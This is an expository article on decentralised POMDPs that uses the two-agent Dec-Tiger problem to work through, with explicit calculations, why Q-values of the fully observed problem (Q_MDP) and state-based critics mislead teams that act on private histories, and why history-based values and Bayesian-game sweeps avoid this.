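# Why state-based Q-values mislead decentralised agents: the Dec-Tiger example and history-based alternatives

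## Teams that cannot see the state, and the Dec-Tiger problem

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team of agents that share one reward but each see only part of the world. The agents may be robots, sensors, network nodes or other programs. They cannot pool their observations while they act, so each must choose its actions using only its own observations and memory. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) credits Daniel Bernstein and colleagues with first proposing the model in 2000. Much research on cooperative planning and learning now uses it.

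Many methods for improving a team's behaviour use a Q-value, which is the total reward the team can expect if it takes a given combination of actions now and follows a stated policy afterwards. The input to the Q-value could be the record of what the agents have done and observed, or it could be the true state of the world, which a simulator can supply during training. The state is more convenient, and many published methods use nothing else. But the agents must later act without knowing the state, so Q-values that are correct for every state can still lead them to poor actions. Dec-Tiger, a puzzle with two agents, two doors and one tiger, is small enough for the reader to trace this error by hand.

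### The model

Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, open with a pair of robots that clear rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin, a large bin takes both, and neither robot can see how full the distant bins are or what its partner is doing. Their formal definition has nine components:

- a set of n agents;
- a finite set of states, where a state s is the full condition of the world at one step;
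- a set of joint actions, where a joint action a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ contains one action per agent;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- a set of joint observations o = ⟨o₁, …, oₙ⟩;
- an observation function P(o | a, s′);
- a reward function R(s, a), one number for the whole team;
- a horizon h, the number of steps for which the team acts;
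- a starting distribution b⁰ over the states.

At each step from 0 to h − 1, every agent picks an action, the team earns R(s, a), the world moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own component of the joint observation. Agents do not see each other's observations or actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, which is the Markov property that gives the model its name.

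The agents do not see the rewards either. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008) explain in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that a reward could reveal the state, and by convention agents learn only through their observations. The team tries to maximise its expected total reward over the h steps. Versions of the problem without a fixed end use a discount factor to shrink later rewards so that the sum stays finite.

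An agent's individual history θᵢ is the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. The joint history θ consists of all the agents' individual histories, and no agent knows it during play. A policy πᵢ assigns an action to every individual history that agent i might have, and the part of the policy that covers a single step is called a decision rule. A joint policy π consists of one policy for each agent.

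Oliehoek and colleagues prove that some optimal joint policy is deterministic, so agents never need to choose randomly. An agent with a deterministic policy can reconstruct its past actions from its observations, so its policy need only map observation sequences to actions. The number of such policies still grows rapidly with the number of steps. With three actions and two observations, as in Dec-Tiger, one agent has 3 policies for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and 14,348,907 for four. For two agents, that makes about 206 trillion pairs of policies at four steps.

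Someone who knew the joint history could work out how likely each state is. That distribution is the joint belief, b(s) = P(s | b⁰, θ), and it changes by Bayes' rule. After joint action a and joint observation o,

b′(s′) = P(o | a, s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

Both a and o in this formula are joint. Agent i knows only aᵢ and oᵢ, so it cannot carry out the update while it acts, even if it knows its teammates' policies. In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003), the agents know each other's policies because a central planner computed them together. But a policy only links a teammate's actions to that teammate's observations, which stay private. Agent i can at most hold a joint probability distribution over the state and its teammates' histories. Nair and colleagues point out that a distribution over states alone is not enough, since the agent must also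 predict its teammates' next actions.

The Q-value of a joint history can now take an exact form. For a joint policy π,

Q^π(θ, a) = Σₛ b(s) [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Σₒ P(o | a, s′) Q^π(θ′, π(θ′)) ],

where θ′ is θ extended by a and o, and the last term drops out at the final step. Apart from a discount factor, this is the equation in Amato (2024), *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. It averages over the states that the joint history leaves open, counts the immediate reward, and adds the value of whichever joint history comes next. The term π(θ′) respects the agents' ignorance: each of them picks its next action from its own part of θ′.

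Much of the difficulty arises because each agent's observations are private. If the agents could broadcast their observations instantly and without penalty, each could compute the joint belief, and the team would act as a single agent with partial observations. If they could see the state, they would not need histories. Oliehoek and Amato describe this fully observable problem, the underlying MDP, in terms of a "puppeteer" who observes the state and controls every agent. Algorithms can solve an MDP in time polynomial in its size, whereas the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. In Dec-Tiger, which has two states and nine joint actions, the puppeteer has only 81 decision rules to choose from at each step.

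### Training with the state, acting without it

In centralised training for decentralised execution, training can use any information, including information the agents will not have when they act. Each agent then acts on its own history alone. In practice, the extra information may be the other agents' policies, the parameters of their neural networks, a joint value estimate or the underlying state. Amato traces the idea to early planning work on Dec-POMDPs, in which a central planner worked out the whole plan and gave each agent its part, and further back to the team decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term.

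Many of these methods are actor-critic methods. Each agent has an actor, a learned policy that reads only what the agent itself has seen and done. A critic, a learned value function, scores the actors' choices during training. The agents don't need the critic after training, so it can use any information the simulator holds. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise giving the critic the state, but they acknowledge that the state is often more concise than a history, is the ground truth, and usually has a value that is easier to learn. They trace the technique's popularity to COMA and MADDPG, two early algorithms with centralised critics.

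In Dec-Tiger, a table of state values needs only 18 entries per step, because there are two states and nine joint actions. After two steps there are 1,296 possible joint histories of actions and observations, so with nine joint actions for each, a table of history values for that step alone needs 11,664 entries.

An actor has to behave the same way in all situations that it cannot tell apart from its history. If the critic scores the left door higher in one state and the right door higher in the other, the actor cannot follow both scores, and training pushes it towards some average of them. Whether that average is the right one depends on which value the critic has learned.

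### Two doors and a tiger

The tiger problem originally had a single agent. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) used it to illustrate actions taken purely to gain information, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) worked it out in more detail. The agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reveals the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85.

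An agent that opens a door without listening has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so it does better to listen first. Kaelbling and colleagues found that, over a long run of play starting from complete uncertainty, the optimal rule is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The agent therefore only needs to remember the difference between the two counts.

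Nair and colleagues added the second agent and modelled the problem as a "Markov team decision problem", which Seuken and Zilberstein treat as equivalent to the Dec-POMDP. Two agents stand in a corridor facing a left door and a right door. The tiger starts behind each door with probability 0.5, and its position is the entire state. At each step, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door, and neither sees what the other has done. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and each agent hears "left" or "right" with equal probability, so the sound gives no information about where the tiger is.

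| What the two agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

Most of these numbers are the sums of the single-agent rewards. The exceptions are opening the tiger door together, which gives −50 instead of −200, and opening different doors, which gives −100 instead of −90. A team is therefore penalised less for opening the tiger door together than for opening different doors. Two agents who open the same door without listening can expect (20 − 50)/2 = −15, while two who open different doors get −100 wherever the tiger is. Nair and colleagues also used a second reward table, which gives 0 for jointly opening the right-hand door when the tiger is behind it. Under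 that table, a team that always opened the right-hand door would average +10 a step without listening, so results for the two tables are not comparable.

Suppose the tiger is on the left and both agents listen once. Both hear it on the left with probability 0.7225, both hear it on the right with probability 0.0225, and they hear it on different sides with probability 0.255. An agent that hears it on the left believes it is there with probability 0.85, and can calculate that its partner heard the same side with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If the partner did, the joint belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97. If not, the two observations cancel and the joint belief returns to 0.5. The agent cannot tell which case it is in, and if both agents simply acted on their own observations, they would open different doors whenever those observations differed.

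As long as both keep listening, the joint belief depends on one number: k, the times the pair has heard "left" minus the times it has heard "right". The probability that the tiger is on the left is

b(left) = 1 / (1 + (0.15/0.85)^k).

So the counter that served the single agent still exists, but each agent knows only its own contribution to it.

Opening a door also makes earlier observations unreliable, because the tiger may have moved. The only observations in the problem are "left" and "right", so an agent that listens while its partner opens a door hears one of these as usual and does not learn of the change. Even an agent that has just opened the tiger door observes neither the attack nor the penalty.

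### Reset or end of play

In this original version, play continues after a door opens, up to the horizon, so the team can win the treasure several times. Oliehoek and colleagues remark that it would arguably be more natural to end the episode when a door opens, or to let the agents find out what was behind it. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) still uses Dec-Tiger as a worked example and describes the reset as a way to keep the game going indefinitely. The many-agent version in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) also keeps the reset and the same two states, but has 3ⁿ joint actions and 2ⁿ joint observations for n agents.

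Some learning experiments instead end the episode when a door is opened, including those in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) and in Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024). With the reset, a team that blindly opens an agreed door at every step loses 15 a step on average, while a team that only listens loses 2 a step. When opening ends the episode, the team takes the expected loss of 15 only once, which is a smaller loss than listening throughout if the horizon is eight steps or more. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues saw agents trained with a centralised critic settle on opening an agreed door at the first step, without listening. A Dec-Tiger score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used, because a central controller that could see the tiger would collect 20h in total over h steps with the reset,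 but only 20 without it.

Even with the rules fixed, "the value of a state" can refer to two quantities. The first is the optimal value of the underlying MDP, which is the expected return from state s and joint action a if a central controller that sees where the tiger is chooses every agent's action from the next step on. Averaging this value over the joint belief gives Q_MDP, an approximation from the planning literature. The second is the state value under the team's own policy, which Lyu, Baisero and colleagues write as Q^π(s, a). It is the expected return from s and a if the agents keep following their current policies, averaged over all the histories that pass through s.

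Both quantities take a state and a joint action as input, so readers can easily mistake an objection to one for an objection to the other, but their values can differ widely. With two steps to go, the tiger on the left and both agents listening now, the underlying MDP gives −2 + 20 = 18, because the puppeteer has both agents open the treasure door at the next step. For a team whose policy is always to listen, the on-policy value of the same state and joint action is −2 − 2 = −4.

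## What a history is worth, and how a team acts on private ones

The history value Q^π(θ, a) is the Q-value of a joint history, and collecting the sums over states shortens its Bellman equation. Let R(θ, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) be the expected immediate reward, and let P(o | θ, a) be the probability of the next joint observation. Then

Q^π(θ, a) = R(θ, a) + Σₒ P(o | θ, a) Q^π(θao, π(θao)),

where θao is θ extended by a and o. For agents that choose at random, Lyu and colleagues replace the final term with an average over the next joint actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

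The calculation starts with the rewards at the last step and works back one step at a time to the empty history, where the value of the first joint action is the value of the whole policy. The state affects the values only through the joint belief, so two histories that give the same joint belief about the tiger's location have the same expected immediate reward for each joint action. Their later rewards can still differ, because the agents' next actions depend on what each agent heard.

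### The best policies for two, three and four steps

In the policy that Oliehoek and Amato present as optimal for horizon 3, both agents listen twice. Each agent then acts on its own two observations. It opens the right door after "left, left", opens the left door after "right, right", and listens again if it has heard one of each.

The policy's value depends on how likely each agent is to open either door or listen again. Wherever the tiger is, both of an agent's observations are correct with probability p = 0.85² = 0.7225, and it opens the treasure door. Both are wrong with probability q = 0.15² = 0.0225, and it opens the tiger door. They differ with probability r = 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, and it listens. The agents' errors are independent, so the probability of each combination of their actions is the product of the individual probabilities. With four steps, the best policy is to listen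 three times and open a door only if all three observations agree, which changes the probabilities to p = 0.6141, q = 0.0034 and r = 0.3825.

| What happens at the last step | Reward | Probability | Horizon 3 | Horizon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 | p² | 0.5220 | 0.3771 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 | q² | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| They open different doors | −100 | 2pq | 0.0325 | 0.0041 |
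| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 | 2pr | 0.3685 | 0.4698 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 | 2qr | 0.0115 | 0.0026 |
| Both listen | −2 | r² | 0.0650 | 0.1463 |

For horizon 3, the expected reward of the last step is

20p² − 50q² − 200pq + 18pr − 202qr − 2r² = 10.44 − 0.03 − 3.25 + 3.32 − 1.16 − 0.13 = 9.19.

The two earlier listens subtract 4, which leaves a total of 5.19. For horizon 4, the same formula gives 10.80 and three listens subtract 6, so the total is 4.80. Oliehoek and colleagues report optimal values of 5.1908 and 4.8028, from a search that always ends with an optimal joint policy. The unrounded totals match these values to four decimal places.

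A longer game is worth less because the team has to act at every step, and even listening has a reward of −2. If the team played the horizon-3 policy and then listened at the fourth step, it would get 5.19 − 2 = 3.19. Postponing the doors by one step uses the same number of listens and earns 1.61 more. The third observation makes the agents more cautious, so they open the treasure door together in 38% of games instead of 52%. But the chance that at least one of them opens the tiger door falls from 4.5% to 0.7%, and with penalties of 50 to 101, this outweighs the treasure they miss.

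With only two steps, the team does best by listening twice, for a total reward of −4, because one observation per agent is too little evidence to justify opening a door. If an agent opens a door at the first step instead, the team loses at least 15 on average and gets no useful observation before the second step.

### The same state after agreement and disagreement

Take the horizon-3 policy just after the first listen, with two steps to go. Suppose both agents heard the tiger on the left, so that the joint belief in that side is about 0.97. The policy tells both agents to listen again, which costs 2. There are then three possibilities:

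- Both hear "left" again, with probability 0.7014. Both open the right door, and the expected reward is 19.93, because the joint belief has risen to 0.999.
- They hear different sides, with probability 0.255. One agent now has two matching observations and opens the right door, while the other listens. The new observations cancel, the joint belief stays at 0.97, and the expected reward is 5.68.
- Both hear "right", with probability 0.0436. Both have mixed observations, so both listen, for −2.

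The history value of listening is therefore −2 + 0.7014 × 19.93 + 0.255 × 5.68 − 0.0436 × 2 = +13.34. It is the same if both agents heard "right".

If the first agent heard "left" and the second heard "right", the joint belief is back at 0.5. The policy again has both agents listen. With probability 0.1275, both hear their first observations repeated, so the first agent opens the right door, the second opens the left door, and the team loses 100. With probability 0.745, only one agent hears its first observation repeated and opens a door, for an expected reward of 5.68. In the remaining 0.1275 of cases, both listen again, for a reward of −2. The value is −2 − 0.1275 × 100 + 0.745 × 5.68 − 0.1275 × 2 = −10.78.

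These two histories are 24 points apart, and both can occur with the tiger behind the same door. Whichever side it is on, the agents disagree after one listen with probability 0.255. The average over the histories is

0.745 × 13.34 + 0.255 × (−10.78) = 7.19,

and by symmetry the team's average prospects are 7.19 whether the tiger is on the left or on the right. Subtracting the 2 for the first listen gives 5.19 again. Someone who looked behind the doors at this point would learn the state exactly, but would learn nothing about whether the agents had agreed, and so could not tell a team with good prospects from one with bad ones.

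The figure of −10.78 is low partly because the agents keep following the same policy. If they knew they had disagreed, they could listen at both remaining steps and lose only 4, but neither agent knows that they disagreed.

### What an agent can maximise

The obvious way to use history values would be to look up the joint history and take the joint action with the highest value. A single controller that received both agents' observations could do this. Two separate agents can't, and the last step of the two-step game is enough to show why. After one listen each, the expected rewards are:

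| What the agents heard | Probability | Both listen | Both open right | Both open left | One opens right, one listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "left" | 0.3725 | −2 | +17.89 | −47.89 | +5.68 |
| Different sides | 0.2550 | −2 | −15 | −15 | −46 |
| Both "right" | 0.3725 | −2 | −47.89 | +17.89 | −97.68 |

Opening different doors gives −100 in every row.

The best entry in the first row has both agents open the right-hand door, and the best entry in the second has both listen. An agent that heard "left" could be in either row. Its own history is the same in both, so it can't open the door in one and listen in the other. It knows that its partner heard the same side with probability 0.745. But if each agent assumes that happened and opens the door opposite the sound it heard, the team's average reward is −12.18, because the agents open different doors in about a quarter of games.

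There are 9⁴ = 6,561 ways to assign a joint action to each of the four joint histories in this example. But each agent can distinguish only two histories, so it has 3² = 9 decision rules, and the two agents together have 9² = 81 pairs of rules.

But an agent can average over what its partner may have heard. Lyu and colleagues define an individual-history value as the team's expected return given one agent's history and action. They prove that it equals the average of the joint-history value over everything that agent does not know. At the last step of the horizon-3 game, if the partner follows the optimal policy, an agent that has heard "left" twice has an individual-history value of 11.06 for opening the right door and 3.72 for listening. For an agent that has heard one of each, the value is −42.32 for opening either door and still 3.72 for listening. In both cases, the action the policy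 prescribes has the higher value. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives 0.745 × 11.06 + 0.255 × 3.72 = 9.19, the same reward as before.

These averages depend on the partner's policy, so improving one agent at a time can get stuck. Suppose one agent opens the left door at once. Its partner's best reply is to open the left door too, since that gives −15 on average, while listening gives −46 and opening the other door gives −100. The first agent can't do better by changing its own policy either, even though both agents would get −2 if they both listened. Oliehoek and Amato use this example to explain the weakness of Nair and colleagues' Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies, which improves each agent's policy in turn while holding the others fixed. Restarting from random policies reduces the risk of getting stuck but does not remove it.

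### One step as a Bayesian game

The agents' decision rules therefore have to be chosen together, before anyone knows what the agents will observe. Game theory models this situation as a Bayesian game, in which each player has some private information, called its type, and chooses an action based only on its type. The game consists of a set of players, their possible actions and types, a probability for every combination of types, and a payoff for every combination of types and actions.

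Oliehoek and Vlassis (2007), in *Q-Value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, match these parts to a single step of a Dec-POMDP. An agent's type is its individual history. A combination of types is then a joint history θ, and its probability follows from the starting distribution, the transition and observation functions, and the decision rules that the team has used so far. The payoff is a Q-value, Q(θ, a), which is the same for all agents because they share one reward. A strategy in the game is a decision rule δᵢ from individual histories to actions, and the solution is the joint decision rule

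δ* = argmax over δ of Σ_θ P(θ) Q(θ, δ(θ)), with δ(θ) = ⟨δ₁(θ₁), …, δₙ(θₙ)⟩.

The maximisation is over entire decision rules and is outside the sum over histories. A controller that knew the joint history θ could maximise inside the sum, separately for each θ.

The table for the two-step game is a Bayesian game of this kind, with the types "heard left" and "heard right". In the best of the 81 pairs of decision rules, both agents listen whatever they heard, which gives −2. The next-best pairs give −4.75. In one of them, one agent opens the right door if it heard "left" and otherwise listens, while its partner always listens. So the value of −4 for horizon 2 does not depend on guessing what sensible agents would do. In the last step of the three-step game, each agent has four types, which makes 81 decision rules per agent and 6,561 pairs. In the best pair, each agent opens a door only after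 two matching observations.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that such a solution is a Nash equilibrium: no agent can raise the payoff by changing only its own rule. All agents have the same payoff, so if one of them could raise it alone, the sum would not have been at its maximum. They also prove that no other equilibrium is better for the team. However, an equilibrium does not always maximise the sum, as in the case of the two agents stuck at the left door.

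Sometimes several solutions tie. If the rules forced both agents to open a door without listening, "both left" and "both right" would each give −15, but if the agents followed different plans, they would get −100. The agents need either a tie-breaking convention agreed in advance or a planner that chooses one solution and gives each agent its part.

### Solving the steps in order

A Dec-POMDP with horizon h becomes a series of h Bayesian games. Oliehoek and Vlassis credit Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues with first using such games for Dec-POMDPs, in an approximate method published in 2004. Oliehoek and colleagues call the general procedure forward-sweep policy computation:

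1. At step 0, every agent has only the empty history. Solve the game to get the first joint decision rule.
2. Use that rule to work out which joint histories can occur at step 1, and with what probabilities. Solve the game over those histories.
3. Continue in the same way to step h − 1. The joint decision rules, in order, make up the joint policy.

The procedure never returns to an earlier step, so any mistake in the payoffs at one step affects the histories the team faces at the next.

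The result depends on the payoffs. Let π* be an optimal joint policy, and let Q* be its history value, so that

Q*(θ, a) = R(θ, a) + Σₒ P(o | θ, a) Q*(θao, π*(θao)).

Oliehoek and Vlassis showed, and Oliehoek and colleagues later stated as a theorem, that a forward sweep with Q* as the payoff yields an optimal joint policy. To see why, suppose the rules chosen so far would give the optimal total if the team followed π* from here on. At the current step, the rule that π* prescribes reaches that total. No other rule can exceed it, because adding any rule and then following π* gives a joint policy, whose total can't be higher than the optimum. Whichever rule has the highest sum therefore keeps the total optimal, so the supposition also holds at the next step.

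In the three-step Dec-Tiger problem, the game at step 0 has nine joint actions. Listening has a Q*-value of 5.19. Opening the same door together has a value of −24.29. The doors contribute −15, the listen that follows contributes −2, and the last step contributes −7.29 because agents who follow π* count the meaningless sound after the opening as one of their two observations. The sweep therefore selects listening. At step 1, the payoffs for listening include the +13.34 and −10.78 worked out earlier, and the sum over joint histories is 7.19. Listening is again the best rule, even though its payoff is −10.78 for the quarter of teams whose observations disagree. No rule could treat those teams differently without also changing what agents do when their observations agree. At step 2, the payoffs are the immediate rewards, and the best rule opens a door after two matching observations.

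Given Q*, the sweep takes much less computation than comparing complete policies. For horizon 4, the four games contain 9, 81, 6,561 and 43,046,721 pairs of decision rules, about 43 million in all, compared with 206 trillion pairs of policies. The last game contains nearly all the pairs of decision rules, because the number of individual histories doubles with each step and each agent's number of decision rules is 3 to the power of that number.

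An agent can take the same action after different histories if they give it the same beliefs about the state and its teammates' histories. Oliehoek and Amato describe a way to merge such histories without loss. In Dec-Tiger, as long as both agents have only listened, the order in which an agent heard "left" and "right" makes no difference. After three observations, an agent then has four distinct cases instead of eight, and the last game shrinks from 43 million pairs of rules to 6,561.

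However, the theorem relies on Q*, the value of an optimal policy, and an optimal policy is what the planner is trying to find. This isn't a problem at the last step, where Q* is just the expected immediate reward. At any earlier step, the planner needs the best decision rule for the following step, which depends on how the team has acted up to then. Oliehoek and Vlassis conjecture that finding Q* may take as much computation as searching through all joint policies.

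In practice, planners therefore replace Q* with an approximation. The sweep still produces decision rules that the agents can carry out with their private histories, but those rules are no longer guaranteed to be the best. Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues, for example, took their payoffs from the underlying MDP.

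## The value of the fully observed problem

A common substitute for Q* is Q_MDP, the optimal Q-value of the underlying MDP averaged over the joint belief. A planner computes it in two stages. The first stage solves the underlying MDP. Working back from the last step, the planner finds

Q_M(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q_M(s′, a′),

where the Q_M on the right has one step fewer to go, and the last term drops out at the final step. The second stage brings back the uncertainty about the present state. For a joint history θ with joint belief b,

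Q_MDP(θ, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q_M(s, a).

Putting the first formula into the second gives

Q_MDP(θ, a) = R(θ, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | θ, a) maxₐ′ Q_M(s′, a′).

The first term is the expected immediate reward, as in the history value, so Q_MDP is correct at the last step. The second term picks the best joint action separately for each next state s′. This requires a single controller who sees s′ and chooses every agent's action, which the real agents lack. Q_MDP is therefore the value of a different problem, in which the team chooses its present action without knowing the state and such a controller chooses all later actions.

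Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced the method for single agents in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, which compares several simple ways of acting under partial observability. According to the paper's abstract, all of them found near-optimal policies for some extremely small problems, but none solved a slightly larger and noisier problem based on robot navigation.

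Two groups then applied Q_MDP to teams. Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, used it for the payoffs of their Bayesian games. They described the resulting policies as locally optimal with respect to the chosen heuristic, which does not establish how good the policies are when the heuristic is wrong. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2005), in MAA*, used Q_MDP as an optimistic estimate to guide an exact search.

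Q_MDP takes very little computation. The planner solves the underlying MDP once, then needs only a sum over states to find the value of a joint history. That value does not depend on the values of later histories, so a forward sweep can skip every history that the policy chosen so far cannot produce. When Oliehoek and colleagues computed Q_MDP for Dec-Tiger, it took too little time to register on a timer with a resolution of 0.01 seconds.

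### Twenty points for every remaining step

In the original Dec-Tiger, a controller that sees the tiger earns 20 at every step. With m steps left, counting the present one, Q_MDP is therefore

Q_MDP(θ, a) = R(θ, a) + 20(m − 1).

The second term is the same for all nine joint actions and every joint history, so Q_MDP ranks actions in Dec-Tiger only by their expected immediate reward, however long the horizon.

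This short-sightedness comes from the symmetry of the problem. The informed controller is equally well off whichever door hides the tiger, so no action can change its expected future reward. If the agents were robots in a building, moving towards the wrong room would delay even a controller that saw everything, and Q_MDP would reflect that delay.

At the start of the game, the joint action in which both agents listen has a Q_MDP of −2 + 40 = 38 for horizon 3 and −2 + 60 = 58 for horizon 4. The best totals a team can actually reach are 5.19 and 4.80. Going from horizon 3 to horizon 4 raises Q_MDP by 20 but lowers the true value by 0.39.

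Q_MDP is an upper bound on the optimal value. Hauskrecht (2000) showed this for single agents in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, and Oliehoek and colleagues extended the result to teams. Hauskrecht's ordering of bounds also includes a looser one, the value for a controller that sees the state before its first action. In Dec-Tiger, this looser bound would be 60 for three steps and 80 for four.

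Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, consider the Q_MDP upper bound too loose to serve as a benchmark for approximate methods. The four-step game supports this view, because someone who had a policy worth 3.19 and knew only that the optimum was at most 58 could not tell whether the policy was nearly optimal or very poor.

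### A door opened one step early

In the four-step game, forward-sweep computation with Q_MDP finds a policy worth 3.19. Its first two choices are correct. At the first step, it selects listening, which has the highest expected reward, −2. After each agent has received one observation, listening is still the best rule, because the next-best pair of decision rules has an expected reward of −4.75.

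At the third step, each agent has two observations. If each opens a door after two matching observations and otherwise listens, the expected immediate reward is 9.19, compared with −2 if both listen again. Q_MDP adds 20 to both figures, so the sweep selects the first option. At least one agent then usually opens a door, which puts the tiger behind a random door, and the best the team can do at the fourth step is listen. The result is the horizon-3 policy followed by one more listen, for a total expected reward of 3.19.

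Oliehoek and colleagues obtained this policy and this value in their experiments. The optimal policy, worth 4.80, has both agents listen again at the third step:

| Decision rule at the third step | Reward at that step | Last step according to Q_MDP | Total according to Q_MDP | Actual last step | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open after two matching observations | 9.19 | 20 | 29.19 | −2 | 7.19 |
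| Both listen | −2 | 20 | 18 | 10.80 | 8.80 |

Q_MDP is 22 points too high for opening and 9.20 too high for listening. Opening is actually worth 1.61 less than listening, but the 12.80 difference between these errors makes it appear to be worth 11.19 more.

The 12.80 points are the value of what the agents know at the last step if they have listened at the third. If they listened but ignored the third observation, they could still open a door at the fourth step by the rule they would have used at the third, and earn 9.19 there instead of −2. Keeping the first two observations usable is therefore worth 11.19, and the third observation adds 1.61.

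Most of the error therefore comes from ignoring the loss of information the agents already have when they open a door. Q_MDP leaves out this loss because it is computed for a controller that will see the tiger's new position anyway, and so loses nothing when the tiger moves.

A wider search did not correct the mistake. Oliehoek and colleagues also ran versions that kept the best two to five continuations of each partial policy instead of one. With Q_MDP, all of them still ended at a value of 3.19 in four-step Dec-Tiger. At the third step, always listening ranks well below fifth, because many rules that open a door only some of the time have a higher immediate reward. For example, if one agent opens a door after two matching observations while its partner always listens, the expected reward is 3.72, compared with −2 when both always listen.

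### Inflated values and wrong rankings

A planner that compares actions uses only the differences between their values. If Q_MDP were 50 points too high for every action, the sweep would still choose correctly. The textbook chapter *Offline Belief State Planning* similarly distinguishes the value a planner computes from the value its policy achieves. Q_MDP may be far above the optimal value, but a policy based on it can never achieve more than that value.

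In the three-step game, Q_MDP badly inflates the values, but the resulting policy is still optimal. At the first step, Q_MDP is 38 for listening and 25 for opening an agreed door. Their actual values, if the team then follows the optimal policy, are 5.19 and −24.29. Q_MDP shrinks the advantage of listening from 29.48 to 13, but still ranks it first. At the second step, listening ranks first again, by 2.75 points. Q_MDP is exact at the third and last step, where the policy from the sweep correctly opens a door after two matching observations.

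Although Q_MDP assigns no value to information, the agents gather the right amount of it at horizon 3. This is because listening happens to have the smallest expected loss until they have two observations each, and there is no later step to save those observations for. Horizon 4 adds such a step, and the agents could use the observations better by waiting for it.

Whether a hasty choice does harm also depends on how many steps remain. Oliehoek and colleagues tested a variant, Skewed Dec-Tiger, in which the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8. If both agents open the right-hand door on the first step, their expected reward is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6. Listening gives −2, so a sweep with Q_MDP has them open the door immediately at any horizon.

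With three steps, this is a bad start. The tiger moves to a random door, and the team can do no better than listen in both remaining steps, for a total of 6 − 4 = 2, while the optimal value is 5.84. With four steps, the same start leaves three steps of ordinary Dec-Tiger, which are worth 5.19, and the total of 11.19 is optimal. In the experiments, the sweep with Q_MDP found the optimal policy at horizon 4, but at horizon 3 it did so only when it kept the five best continuations.

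The ranking error at the first step thus loses 3.84 points in the shorter game and disappears in the longer one. The Q_MDP values of the two joint actions differ by 8 points in both games, so a planner could not tell from these values that the games differ in this way.

### Why information counts for nothing

Dec-Tiger is one case of a more general argument that Q_MDP undervalues information. The argument runs as follows:

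1. Q_MDP values everything after the present action as if a controller who sees the state were going to handle it.
2. Such a controller gains nothing from observations. The observation function P(o | a, s′) does not appear in the formula, and the agents' hearing affects Q_MDP only through the belief they already hold. If the agents in Dec-Tiger heard pure noise, the first listen would still have a Q_MDP of 58 at horizon 4, although the best possible total would be −8.
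3. In the actual problem, an extra observation can raise the value of the best policy and cannot lower it, since an agent is free to ignore what it has observed.
4. Q_MDP therefore leaves out a benefit that informative actions have and uninformative ones lack. If two actions are alike in every other respect, it ranks them equally when the informative one should come first.
5. The omission changes the team's choice only if an uninformative action has the higher Q_MDP and the information was worth more than the difference.

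*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) proves the third point for a single agent. The point also holds for a team whose planner chooses all the decision rules together, because the planner can always choose rules that ignore the new observation.

Arora and colleagues also state a stronger result about informative actions, which they define as actions that yield an observation but that a controller who sees the state would never take. They conclude that if the information from such an action adds more value than taking the action loses, methods based on the underlying MDP must fall short of the optimum by at least the difference. The proof assumes that these methods never choose an action that the informed controller would avoid in every state.

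That assumption does not hold for Q_MDP. The informed controller in Dec-Tiger never listens, yet the sweep with Q_MDP selects listening at the first two steps. Opening either door is excellent in one state and terrible in the other, so listening can have the best average value even though it is mediocre in both.

Arora and colleagues' own tiger example has the same problem. Its single agent gets 100 for opening the right door and 0 for the wrong one, and can listen, for a reward of −1, to learn the tiger's position with certainty. They give the true values as 50 for opening a door and 99 for listening, which are the values in a game that ends when a door opens. In that game, Q_MDP is also 50 for either door and −1 + 100 = 99 for listening, so an agent using it would listen, not open a door as they conclude. The 100 they report for the doors is the value for a controller that sees the state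 before it chooses, which is Hauskrecht's looser bound.

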